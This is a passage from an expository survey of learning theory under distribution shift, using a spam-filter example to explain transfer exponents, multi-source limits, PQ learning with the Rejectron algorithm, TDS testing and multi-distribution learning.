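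When the best source and target filters differ, the source rate includes a fixed penalty equal to the excess target error of the best source filter. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) proved in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* that this penalty is unavoidable in general. It is often far smaller than a divergence, as in the example of a newsletter that only the new user wants, where it is 5 points, and the thresholds example, where it is 0. Estimating the penalty still takes target labels.

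They also studied a provider that has to choose among nested classes, such as neural networks of increasing width, where the exponent can differ between classes. For any non-decreasing list of exponents of at least 1, they constructed a pair of distributions on which networks of width 1, 2, 3 and so on have exactly those exponents, while the penalty falls with width. A learner that knew the exponents and penalties could choose the class with the best compromise between them. A learner that doesn't know them can match the result for the smallest class that contains the overall best source filter, or fall back on target data, but it can't guarantee more, and its loss compared with the informed choice can be arbitrarily large. Structural risk minimisation has no comparable problem when training and test data share a distribution.

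### Several sources and the no-free-lunch theorem

A provider with many groups of existing users that knows each group's transfer exponent can sort the groups by exponent and pool the data from the best few. Hanneke and Kpotufe's multitask paper proves that, up to logarithms, this is the best use of the data when the same filter is best for everyone. It also proves a limit for learners without such knowledge. For any β below 1, if each group supplies fewer than 2/β − 1 labels and there are enough groups, no such learner can guarantee a lower error than the target labels alone allow. But a learner that is given only the ranking of the groups can make the error as small as desired.

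This is because noisy groups can look like good ones by chance. Suppose the provider has to learn the right label for one newsletter. Twenty good groups receive only that newsletter and always label it correctly. A million noisy groups receive it in one e-mail out of ten and label it correctly barely more than half the time. Each group supplies two labelled e-mails. About 2,500 noisy groups supply two copies of the newsletter with the wrong label, and about 2,500 supply two with the right one. The good groups add 20 to the second number, but chance typically moves the difference between the two by about 70. Given a ranking of the groups, the provider would only need to look at the first one.

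Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed the limit on labels per group, which had made the theorem almost vacuous for β close to 1. Their version holds for arbitrarily large samples, but the number of groups must grow exponentially with the sample size per group. At 100 labels per group, it requires far more groups than any provider has. The theorem rules out a method that works for every problem, but one could still exist for ordinary problems with a handful of sources. Pooling all the data is nearly optimal when β = 1, and an approximate ranking of the sources is often enough at other noise levels.

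In other tasks, even a few sources with unknown biases can make estimates much less accurate. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) consider estimating d numbers, such as the coefficients of a regression, when each source has an unknown bias. They compare the best estimator that is given no information about the biases with one that is given a bound on the size of each. With one source, the first estimator's squared error is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, it can be larger by a factor of order n/(d·n₀), where n is the size of each source sample and n₀ that of the target sample. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and n₀ = 100, this factor is about 100.

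To see why, suppose one source is unbiased and the other slightly biased. The target sample is enough to identify the unbiased source only if the two estimates differ by more than the target sample's error in the direction of that difference, about 1/√n₀. If they differ by less, choosing the biased source can add up to about 1/n₀ to the squared error, while the unbiased source alone has an error of about d/n. Knowing the order of the biases, or that bad sources are far from the target, reduces this added error.

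### Using both samples at once

The rate for one source suggests that a provider can do no better than it would with the more useful of its two samples alone. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026; first version 2024) examines when this is true. It defines the *weak modulus of transfer*, written W(ε) here, as the largest target excess error of any filter whose source excess error is at most ε. Older distance measures all give upper bounds on W. The table shows these bounds at ε = 1% for the first thresholds example and for the super-transfer example, in which existing users' scores are evenly spread.

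| Measure | First example | Super-transfer example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak modulus W | 2% | 0.02% |
| Transfer exponent, with its constant | 2% | 0.02% |
| Largest gap between source and target error, among filters with source error up to 1% | 2% | 1.98% |
| The same gap, among all filters | 26% | 13.5% |
| HΔH-divergence | 51% | 26% |

Comparing only filters that do well on the source removes most of the excess. The comparison still misses super-transfer because it counts the gap between source and target error even when the target error is lower.

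If only W is known about the two distributions, the best possible guarantee is the smaller of the target rate and W evaluated at the source rate, so one of the two samples is redundant. Combining the samples can give a much better guarantee in some cases. Suppose each e-mail has two scores, A and B, between 0 and 1, and is spam when A exceeds 1/2. The scores are always equal in existing users' mail and independent in the new user's mail. H contains thresholds on either score, so d = 2.

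A threshold on B at 1/2 makes no errors at the source but misclassifies half of the new user's mail, so W is at least 50% however small ε is. Ten target labels alone give an error of about d/m_T, or 20%. But 100,000 source labels determine the threshold to within about 0.002%, leaving only the choice between A and B, which the ten target labels get right about 999 times in 1,000. The *strong modulus* captures this gain from combining source and target labels by considering only the filters that also do well at the target.

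The usual methods differ in how much of this they can exploit.

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Pool both samples and run ERM | A larger source sample with reversed labels outvotes the target |
| Choose between two finished filters on target labels | The precision depends on the number of target labels |
| Minimise target error among good source filters | Fails if every good source filter is bad for the new user |
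| Keep the source filter unless the target filter is clearly better | Attains the better single-sample rate, but can miss the combined gain |

In the two-score example, the last method may obtain the filter on B from the source data but reject it in favour of the filter trained on ten labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead compute the set of near-best filters on the source data and the set on the target data, and return any filter that belongs to both. If the sets don't overlap, they return the filter with the lowest source error among those that are near-best on the target. They prove that, up to constants, this method attains the strong-modulus rate without prior knowledge of the distributions and never does worse than using the better of the two samples alone. Searching for such a filter is practical in linear regression, but they leave open how to do it for classifiers in general.

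They also prove that the strong modulus offers no improvement when both the loss and the class are convex, as in linear regression with squared loss. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, nevertheless found an improvement in a convex regression problem. Target inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, source inputs have density 4x³, and the learner knows only that the function has a bounded slope. With 100 million source examples alone or one million target examples alone, the squared error is of order 10⁻⁴. With both, it is of order 2·10⁻⁵, because the target examples cover the region near 0, where the source has almost none, and the source examples reduce the error elsewhere.

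The results are compatible because they concern different worst cases. Hanneke and Kpotufe's lower bounds are for the worst pair of distributions with a given modulus, while Zhou and Yang fix the pair and vary the function. Hanneke and Kpotufe say it is unclear whether their moduli give tight rates in such nonparametric problems.

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) extends the analysis to unbounded inputs, for which the nonparametric version of the transfer exponent is infinite. It replaces the exponent with the average of a negative power of the source density over the target distribution. The rate depends on the largest power for which this average is finite and on the two sample sizes. Either the better sample alone sets the rate, or the contributions of the two samples multiply to give a faster one.

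Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, calculate how many target examples the source data are worth when the target data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, such as one person's handwriting within a large collection of images. If the surface has two dimensions and the source data fill ten, a million source examples are worth about 100 target examples for estimating a function's value at one target point when its slope is bounded. They are worth about 2,200 if the function has four bounded derivatives, because a smoother function lets the learner use examples from further away.

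In all of these regression results, and whenever ρ is finite, the worth of the source sample keeps growing with its size. It stops growing if the source's best boundary is slightly wrong for the target. Chen and Feng measure this for classifiers with a linear boundary, using the strength s of the source's signal in the target's direction and a limit τ on how far the source's signal tilts away from it. Up to constants, m_S source labels are worth

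s²/(1/m_S + τ²)

target labels. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, a sample of 10,000 source labels is worth 96 target labels, and no number of source labels is worth more than 100. Chen and Feng's method attains the resulting error rate up to a logarithm without knowing s or τ, by checking its choices against separate target labels.

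## Guarantees without a divergence term, 2020 to 2026

The HΔH bound is large whenever some pair of filters in H disagrees much more often on the new user's mail than on existing users' mail, even if the provider's own filter handles the new mail well. Since 2020, researchers have proved guarantees without a divergence term. They let the filter decline to answer, let the learner reject a whole mailbox, or train on many distributions and require low error on each.

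### Refusing individual e-mails

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied filters that can answer "spam", "legitimate" or nothing at all. They named the model *PQ learning*, after their letters P for the source distribution and Q for the target. The learner receives m labelled source e-mails and m unlabelled target e-mails, and one filter f in H labels both mailboxes without mistakes. For every pair of distributions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's filter must satisfy

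share of source mail refused + share of target mail answered wrongly ≤ ε.

No learner can limit refusals at the target in the same way, because a new user's mail may be entirely unfamiliar. But a low refusal rate at the source carries over to the extent that the mailboxes overlap. The refusal rate at the target exceeds the source rate by at most the total variation distance, measured here from 0 to 1 instead of on the 0 to 2 scale of d₁. If no kind of mail is more than Λ times as common at the target as at the source, the target rate is also at most Λ times the source rate. In the newsletter example, the total variation distance is 0.55 and newsletters are 12 times as common at the target. If a filter refuses 2% of the source mail, it refuses at most 57% of the target mail by the first limit and at most 24% by the second.

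The learner must also see the target mail before it decides what to refuse. Any filter trained on a finite sample mislabels some messages, and the new user's mail could consist entirely of copies of one of them. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so the learner can detect the problem only by seeing how many copies there are.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues called their algorithm Rejectron. To see how it works, suppose scores for existing users' mail are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and mail scoring above 0.4 is spam. Half of the new user's mail scores in the same range, and the other half scores between 1 and 2. H contains the interval filters.

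1. Run ERM on the labelled source e-mails to get a filter h with no mistakes on the sample. Here h flags scores from 0.4 to 1.
2. Among the filters in H that agree with h on every source e-mail, find the filter c that disagrees with h on the most target e-mails. Here c flags scores from 0.4 to 2, and it disagrees with h on half of the target mail.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, refuse every e-mail on which they disagree, now and in future. Here that means all scores above 1.
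4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the target e-mails that remain, and stop when no c disagrees with h on more than a share ε. Here the algorithm stops after one round, because the remaining candidates differ from h only in the narrow gap between two neighbouring source scores near 0.4.

The finished filter classifies the familiar half of the mail and abstains on the other half. If H contained only thresholds, step 2 would find no serious disagreement, and the filter would classify all the mail correctly.

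The true rule f is a candidate in step 2, since it agrees with h on the whole source sample. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target e-mails that it still answers, f would disagree with h on all of its errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm must therefore refuse the e-mails that h would get wrong, except for a share ε. This argument uses no property of the target distribution, so it needs no divergence term.

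Rejectron's guarantee requires f to belong to H and to be the same for both mailboxes. It can fail for users such as A and B, whose scores all end in an even digit. With threshold filters, Rejectron classifies all the new mail, correctly for A but all of it wrongly for B, whose rule is not in H. If H also contains a filter that flags even last digits, that filter agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it on the whole target. Rejectron then refuses all the new mail for both users, which avoids wrong answers but leaves them without a filter. The HΔH bound was vacuous in this same case.

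Step 2 runs ERM once on an artificial data set with m + 1 copies of each source e-mail under h's label and one copy of each remaining target e-mail under the opposite label. Disagreeing with h on one source e-mail therefore adds more errors than disagreeing on all the target e-mails can remove. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

### Why the rate is a square root

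The bound on refusals uses a ghost sample, like the 1989 bound for classifiers with no mistakes. Rejectron never refuses an e-mail from its own source sample. Now draw m more e-mails from the source. The filter h and the fewer than 1/ε filters c determine which e-mails are refused, so on the 2m e-mails there are at most about (2m)^(2d/ε) possible patterns of refusals. The rest of the 1989 argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new source e-mails refused is at most

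(1/m)·( (2d/ε)·log₂(2m) + log₂(1/δ) ).

A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rounds, and so more refusals. Errors and refusals are about equal when ε is √(2d·log₂(2m)/m). Ignoring logarithms, the guarantee is therefore of order √(d/m) under any shift, compared with d/m for ordinary learning without label noise.

For d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula limits errors to 17% of the target sample and refusals to 17% of a new source sample. The theorem for future mail has larger constants and allows errors on 57% of it, which is vacuous. Lowering that limit to 10%, with refusals at 5%, requires about 440,000 e-mails from each mailbox. With a million from each, the sample version limits both errors and refusals to 2%, or errors to 1% and refusals to 4.2% if the provider prefers fewer errors.

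Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on the order √(d/m) for every class. To see where the square root comes from, suppose that 316 rare messages each make up 1 in 10,000 of existing users' e-mails. The new user receives only these messages, in equal shares. Ten of the 316, chosen at random, are spam, and H contains every filter that blocks at most ten messages.

A source sample of 10,000 e-mails misses about 116 of the rare messages. Refusing one of these adds 1/10,000 to the source refusal rate. Passing it as legitimate is wrong with probability about 10/316, and the message makes up 1/316 of the target mail, so this adds about 1/10,000 to the expected target error. Whatever the learner does with the missing messages, the refusal rate and expected error they add total about 1%, ten times d/m. More unlabelled mail from the new user would not reduce this total.

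### Adversaries, noise and practice

The guarantee for the target sample also holds against an opponent who knows the source data, the filter h and the algorithm, and who replaces any of the new user's e-mails with others. Rejectron still makes errors on at most a share ε of the altered mail, and it rarely refuses the e-mails that the opponent left alone. Methods that decide on refusals without looking at the target mail have no such protection. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters, then built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few misclassified ones. SelectiveNet, an existing method with refusals, refused 24% of these test images and still had an error rate of 77%. A one-round version of Rejectron, which trains a classifier to tell source images from test images, had low error and refused few images at a well-chosen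 threshold.

Label noise weakens the guarantee considerably. If the best filter in H has an error of up to η on both mailboxes, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below √(η/8). This limit is 3.5% for η = 1% and 6.1% for η = 3%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that refusals can fall unevenly on groups of people, for example when a system that classifies gender from photographs was trained on few dark-skinned faces. In such cases they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning.

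Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three practical obstacles to using Rejectron: it handles only two labels, it has no protection against overfitting, and its artificial data set grows as m², so 10,000 e-mails require 100 million copies. They replace the copies with a small weight on each target example and add a disagreement loss that works with many classes. Their method, the Detectron, trains one group of classifiers to disagree with the original classifier on the new data and another to disagree with it on unseen source data. If the first group disagrees much more often, the Detectron reports a harmful shift. It outperformed earlier tests, especially with only ten new examples, but it does not bound the error.

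*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapted Rejectron to a system that imitates an expert over many steps and refuses by stopping. An example is a car that learned to drive on dry roads and now meets snow. The learner sees the expert's actions in the old conditions, but only the situations that result from them in the new ones. The system acts until another policy that fits the old data would act differently. Using Rejectron separately at each of 100 steps would require 10,000 times as much data as this method, which treats the whole sequence at once.

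### Accepting or rejecting a whole mailbox

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024; first released in 2023) defines a model called *TDS learning*, which uses a coarser kind of refusal. The learner sees the same data as in PQ learning, and either accepts the target distribution and returns a filter, or rejects the whole distribution. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

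- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the filter's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution at the source and the target, the learner accepts.

A learner can be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting, so neither condition means much alone. A learner that satisfies both may still reject a harmless shift.

Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner, measures the share of fresh target e-mails that the resulting filter refuses, and rejects the mailbox if that share is above roughly 2ε. Without a shift, the filter refuses only about a share ε, so the TDS learner accepts. If it accepts, the errors and the refused e-mails together make up at most about 3ε of the mail, so the filter can answer the refused ones arbitrarily and its total error stays within that bound.

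The HΔH-divergence also gives a test. For d = 10 and 100,000 unlabelled e-mails from each mailbox, half the measured divergence is within 0.09 of its true value with 95% probability, so the provider can accept if half the measured divergence is at most 0.09. Without a shift, the test accepts with 95% probability. If it accepts, the target error is at most the source error plus λ plus 18 percentage points. The test rejects in the newsletter example because half the divergence is 0.55, although the filter's error on the new mail is only 12.4%.

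This test needs little data but a great deal of computation. All known ways of computing the divergence take exponential time, even for linear filters. Klivans and colleagues replace it with a comparison of *moments*, the averages of products of features:

1. Estimate every moment up to some degree k on the target mail, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from its value at the source.
2. Otherwise accept, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the source labels, and flag an e-mail when the polynomial is positive.

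The method works when the output of each filter in H always lies between two polynomials of degree k whose average squared gap is small at the source. The squared gap is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so if the source and target moments match up to degree 2k, the gap is small at the target too. For the same reason, the fitted polynomial, which is close to the enclosing pair at the source, is also close to it at the target, where the pair encloses the unknown true labels.

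With n features and moments up to degree k, the run time is of order n^O(k). For 100 features there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four. The required degree depends on the class and on the source distribution, which Klivans and colleagues assume to be Gaussian or another well-behaved distribution. They assume nothing about the target. For linear filters and Gaussian source data with label noise, the run time is about n^(1/ε²), or 10²⁰⁰ steps for ε = 0.1 and 100 features, ignoring constants. Without noise, they also check directly that few target e-mails fall where the plausible filters disagree, and the exponent drops to order log(1/ε).

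Some classes take longer to learn in the TDS model than in the ordinary one. For filters that can only switch from "legitimate" to "spam" as features are added, ordinary learning takes time of order 2^√n, up to lower-order factors in the exponent, but any TDS learner takes time exponential in n. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the model to regression. It gives a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, provided that the source data are bounded and polynomials of the data rarely take extreme values.

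### What λ does to the test

Klivans and colleagues proved that, with noisy labels, soundness can guarantee at best an error of order λ. A TDS learner with threshold filters accepts user B's mailbox and misclassifies every message in it, which is consistent with the guarantee because λ is 1.

The standard guarantee for noisy labels was L* + λ + ε, where L* is the smallest source error in H. Without any shift, λ is 2L*, so the learner could have three times the error of the best filter. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the first term in November 2026 by measuring something different. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a filter h is the largest value, over all f in H, of

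(rate at which h and f disagree on the target) − (source error of f).

Source labels and unlabelled target mail are enough to estimate it. By the triangle inequality, the target error of h is at most its disagreement with the best joint filter h* plus the target error of h*. Adding and subtracting the source error of h* gives

target error ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

Suppose again that both users receive the same mail, every filter passes the 10% that is image spam, and h gets everything else right. Any other filter f makes the same mistakes as h on image spam, plus one for every e-mail on which it disagrees with h. The difference is therefore −10% for every f, and the bound is −10% + 20% = 10%, which is the true error, whereas the HΔH bound was 30%.

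Stavropoulos proposes a small shift multiaccuracy error as the new soundness condition. A learner that meets it can also be turned into an ordinary agnostic learner, so the known hardness results for agnostic learning carry over. As a result, algorithms that use only averages over the data need run time of at least order n^(1/ε) for linear filters with Gaussian source data. The benchmark does not make λ observable.

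### How much computation refusals take

Rejectron relies on exact ERM, which is intractable even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning needs only *reliable learning*, and that the two are equivalent up to polynomial factors. In spam filtering, for example, a reliable learner must find a filter that almost never blocks legitimate mail and misses little more spam than the best filter in H that never blocks legitimate mail. It must do this even when the labels are arbitrarily noisy, and also when the roles of spam and legitimate mail are swapped.

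The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first learns a filter c from the source labels. It then mixes equal parts of the source and target mail that c passes, keeping the true labels of the source mail and marking all the target mail as spam. A reliable learner trained on this mixture flags almost no legitimate source mail, so nearly everything it flags is target mail. The algorithm refuses to classify whatever the learner flags, and repeats the process until the learner flags almost nothing more. It then treats the e-mails that c flags in the same way. If the remaining target mail still contained much real spam, the true rule f would be a reliable filter that flags it, so the learner would find something to flag.

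The opposite direction starts from any mail with noisy labels and runs a PQ learner with the legitimate mail as the source and the spam as the target. A filter that flags every message the learner flags or refuses to classify is reliable.

The equivalence places PQ learning between ordinary noise-free learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. Filters that flag an e-mail when an odd number of chosen words occur are easy to PQ-learn, because the learner can abstain on every e-mail whose label does not follow from the sample by simple algebra. No efficient agnostic learner for these filters is known. Filters that flag an e-mail when all the chosen words occur are easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient way to learn any "or" of such filters (a DNF formula), a problem that dates from Valiant's 1984 paper.

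*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a PQ learner from any TDS learner that works for all source distributions. Rejecting whole mailboxes is therefore no easier than refusing individual e-mails. When the TDS learner rejects, its decision reveals a difference between the source and target samples of size m. This difference yields a rule that tells a single source e-mail from a single target e-mail with an advantage of order 1/m over guessing. Combining many such rules divides the mail into three kinds of region. In some, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a filter. In others, nearly all the mail comes from the target, and the PQ learner refuses it. The rest contain almost no target mail.

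If DNF formulas are hard to learn, as is widely believed, then TDS learning of linear filters is intractable without assumptions on the source data. The same paper gives an efficient method for linear filters when the provider can choose e-mails and ask for their labels before seeing the new user's mail.

### Filters for well-behaved source data

Efficient PQ learning is possible for many classes if the source distribution is Gaussian, or uniform over yes-or-no features. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) gave the first such algorithms in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the moment test can reject a mailbox whose total variation distance from the source is far below ε, because a few extreme e-mails can change a high moment. Their replacement requires only that, for every polynomial p of degree k, the average of p² over the target mail is not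 much larger than at the source. If some p violates this, e-mails with very large p² are nearly all from the target, and the algorithm refuses to classify them.

The method covers linear filters, intersections of them, decision trees and small formulas. It also gives *tolerant* TDS learners, which must accept a mailbox whose distribution has shifted by a total variation distance of order ε. For PQ learning of linear filters with label noise, the run time rises to about n^(1/ε⁴).

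Earlier PQ methods required each function in the class to lie between two polynomials with a small average *squared* gap. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) relaxed this condition, requiring only a small average gap. For DNF formulas, this lowers the required polynomial degree exponentially.

The algorithm first learns a filter g from the source labels. It then compares *Chow parameters*, which are averages of polynomials multiplied by g's output (1 for spam and 0 otherwise), between source and target. It cannot require them to match, because they can differ even when g is right everywhere. For example, if source scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, target scores from 0 to 1, and g flags positive scores, the average output of g doubles. The algorithm requires only that no such average is more than a fixed factor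 larger at the target, and it applies the same condition to the mail that g passes. When some polynomial violates this condition, the algorithm refuses the e-mails on which that polynomial is largest and checks again.

The table gives run times for PQ learning at a fixed error and refusal rate.

| Class of filters | Source distribution | Best earlier run time | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
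| Threshold on a quadratic polynomial | Uniform, yes-or-no features | 2^O(n) | Polynomial in n |
| Any combination of a fixed number of linear filters | Log-concave, such as a Gaussian | None known | Polynomial in n |
| DNF formula with s terms | Uniform, yes-or-no features | About n^√s | n^O(log² s) |
| Circuit of size s and depth t | Uniform, yes-or-no features | About n^√s, formulas only | n^((log s)^O(t)) |

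With noisy labels, a refusal rate of η at the source leads to an error of at most

λ_T + (λ_S + L*)/η + ε,

where λ_S and λ_T are the source and target errors of the best joint filter. If λ_S and L* are both 1% and the filter refuses 10% of source mail, the middle term alone is 20%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as the sharpest known dependence on these quantities.

These results depend on knowing the form of the source distribution, which is a strong assumption for real e-mail. They are also of little use at the sample sizes that occur in practice, because the exponents leave out constant factors.

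### One filter for many distributions

A refusal or a rejection leaves the new user without a filter. A provider that can label mail from k groups of users can instead use *multi-distribution learning* to look for one filter that works for all of them. Let ν be the smallest error that a filter in H can achieve on the group where it does worst. The learner must return a filter whose error on every group is at most ν + ε.

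Solving k separate agnostic problems takes on the order of kd/ε² labels and gives k filters. MDL-Hedge-VC, an algorithm from 2024, learns one filter for all groups with about (d + k)/ε² labels, up to logarithms. The d term counts the labels for learning the filter once, and the k term counts those for measuring its error on each group, so that the algorithm can give more weight to the groups with high error. For d = 10, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 44,000 labels instead of 400,000, leaving out constants. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) refines the analysis to (d + k)(ε + ν)/ε², which is 2,640 labels when ν is 1%.

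The saving can disappear when the labels are nearly clean. Learning a single distribution with a bounded rate of label noise takes only about d/ε labels, but checking one filter on all k distributions can still take k/ε². *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) therefore recommends learning each distribution separately when d is much smaller than 1/ε. For d = 10, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, separate learning takes about 100,000 labels, while the checks alone can take about a million.

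A low error on every group gives a low error on every mixture of the groups, with no divergence term. If the two groups are newsletters and personal messages, the filter in the newsletter example is wrong on 20% of one and 1% of the other, so its error on any mixture is at most 20%. The provider does not need to know that newsletters will rise to 60%, which it did need to know when reweighting several sources. But the guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups that the provider sampled. It is also weaker when groups disagree, because disagreement raises ν. With the newsletter that only the new user wants, for example, ν is at least 5%.

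### How many distributions are enough

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) consider distributions that the provider has not sampled. They assume that users, each with their own distribution of labelled mail, are drawn independently from one large population. The learner sees mail from some users and must return a filter whose error is at most τ for all but a share γ of the population. The only other assumption is that some filter in H has error at most τ − α for every user.

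For a finite class, the first section's argument for the realizable case applies almost unchanged, with users in place of e-mails. The learner picks the filter whose largest error over the sampled users is smallest. If the provider knows every filter's error on each sampled user's mail, ln(|H|/δ)/γ users are enough. For the 2¹⁰⁰ watch lists, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 723 users, however different their mail is.

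For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues replace the VC dimension with the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of distributions is shattered if, for every subset, some filter in H has error below τ − α on each distribution in the subset and above τ on each of the rest. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set, and it determines how many distributions the learner must sample, up to logarithmic factors.

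The new dimension is at most of order d·log(1/α), and some classes and families of distributions reach this order. Every class with a finite VC dimension can therefore be learned in this sense. The dimension can be far smaller than d. If all filters in H give the same labels to the mail that occurs in the family, the learner needs no samples. If all the distributions are close under a modified H-divergence, the dimension is 1. So a small divergence reduces the number of distributions needed, but the guarantee also holds when the divergence is large.

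Requiring an error of at most τ for nearly every user is stricter than requiring a low average error, because an average of 25% could mean that the filter is perfect for three quarters of users and always wrong for the rest. The stricter requirement still leaves a share γ of users without a guarantee, and the provider cannot tell from unlabelled mail whether a particular new user is one of them.

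The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution also remains, but it now applies to users instead of e-mails. If the provider samples users from only one country and then opens the service in another, the guarantee based on the 723 sampled users does not cover the new ones.
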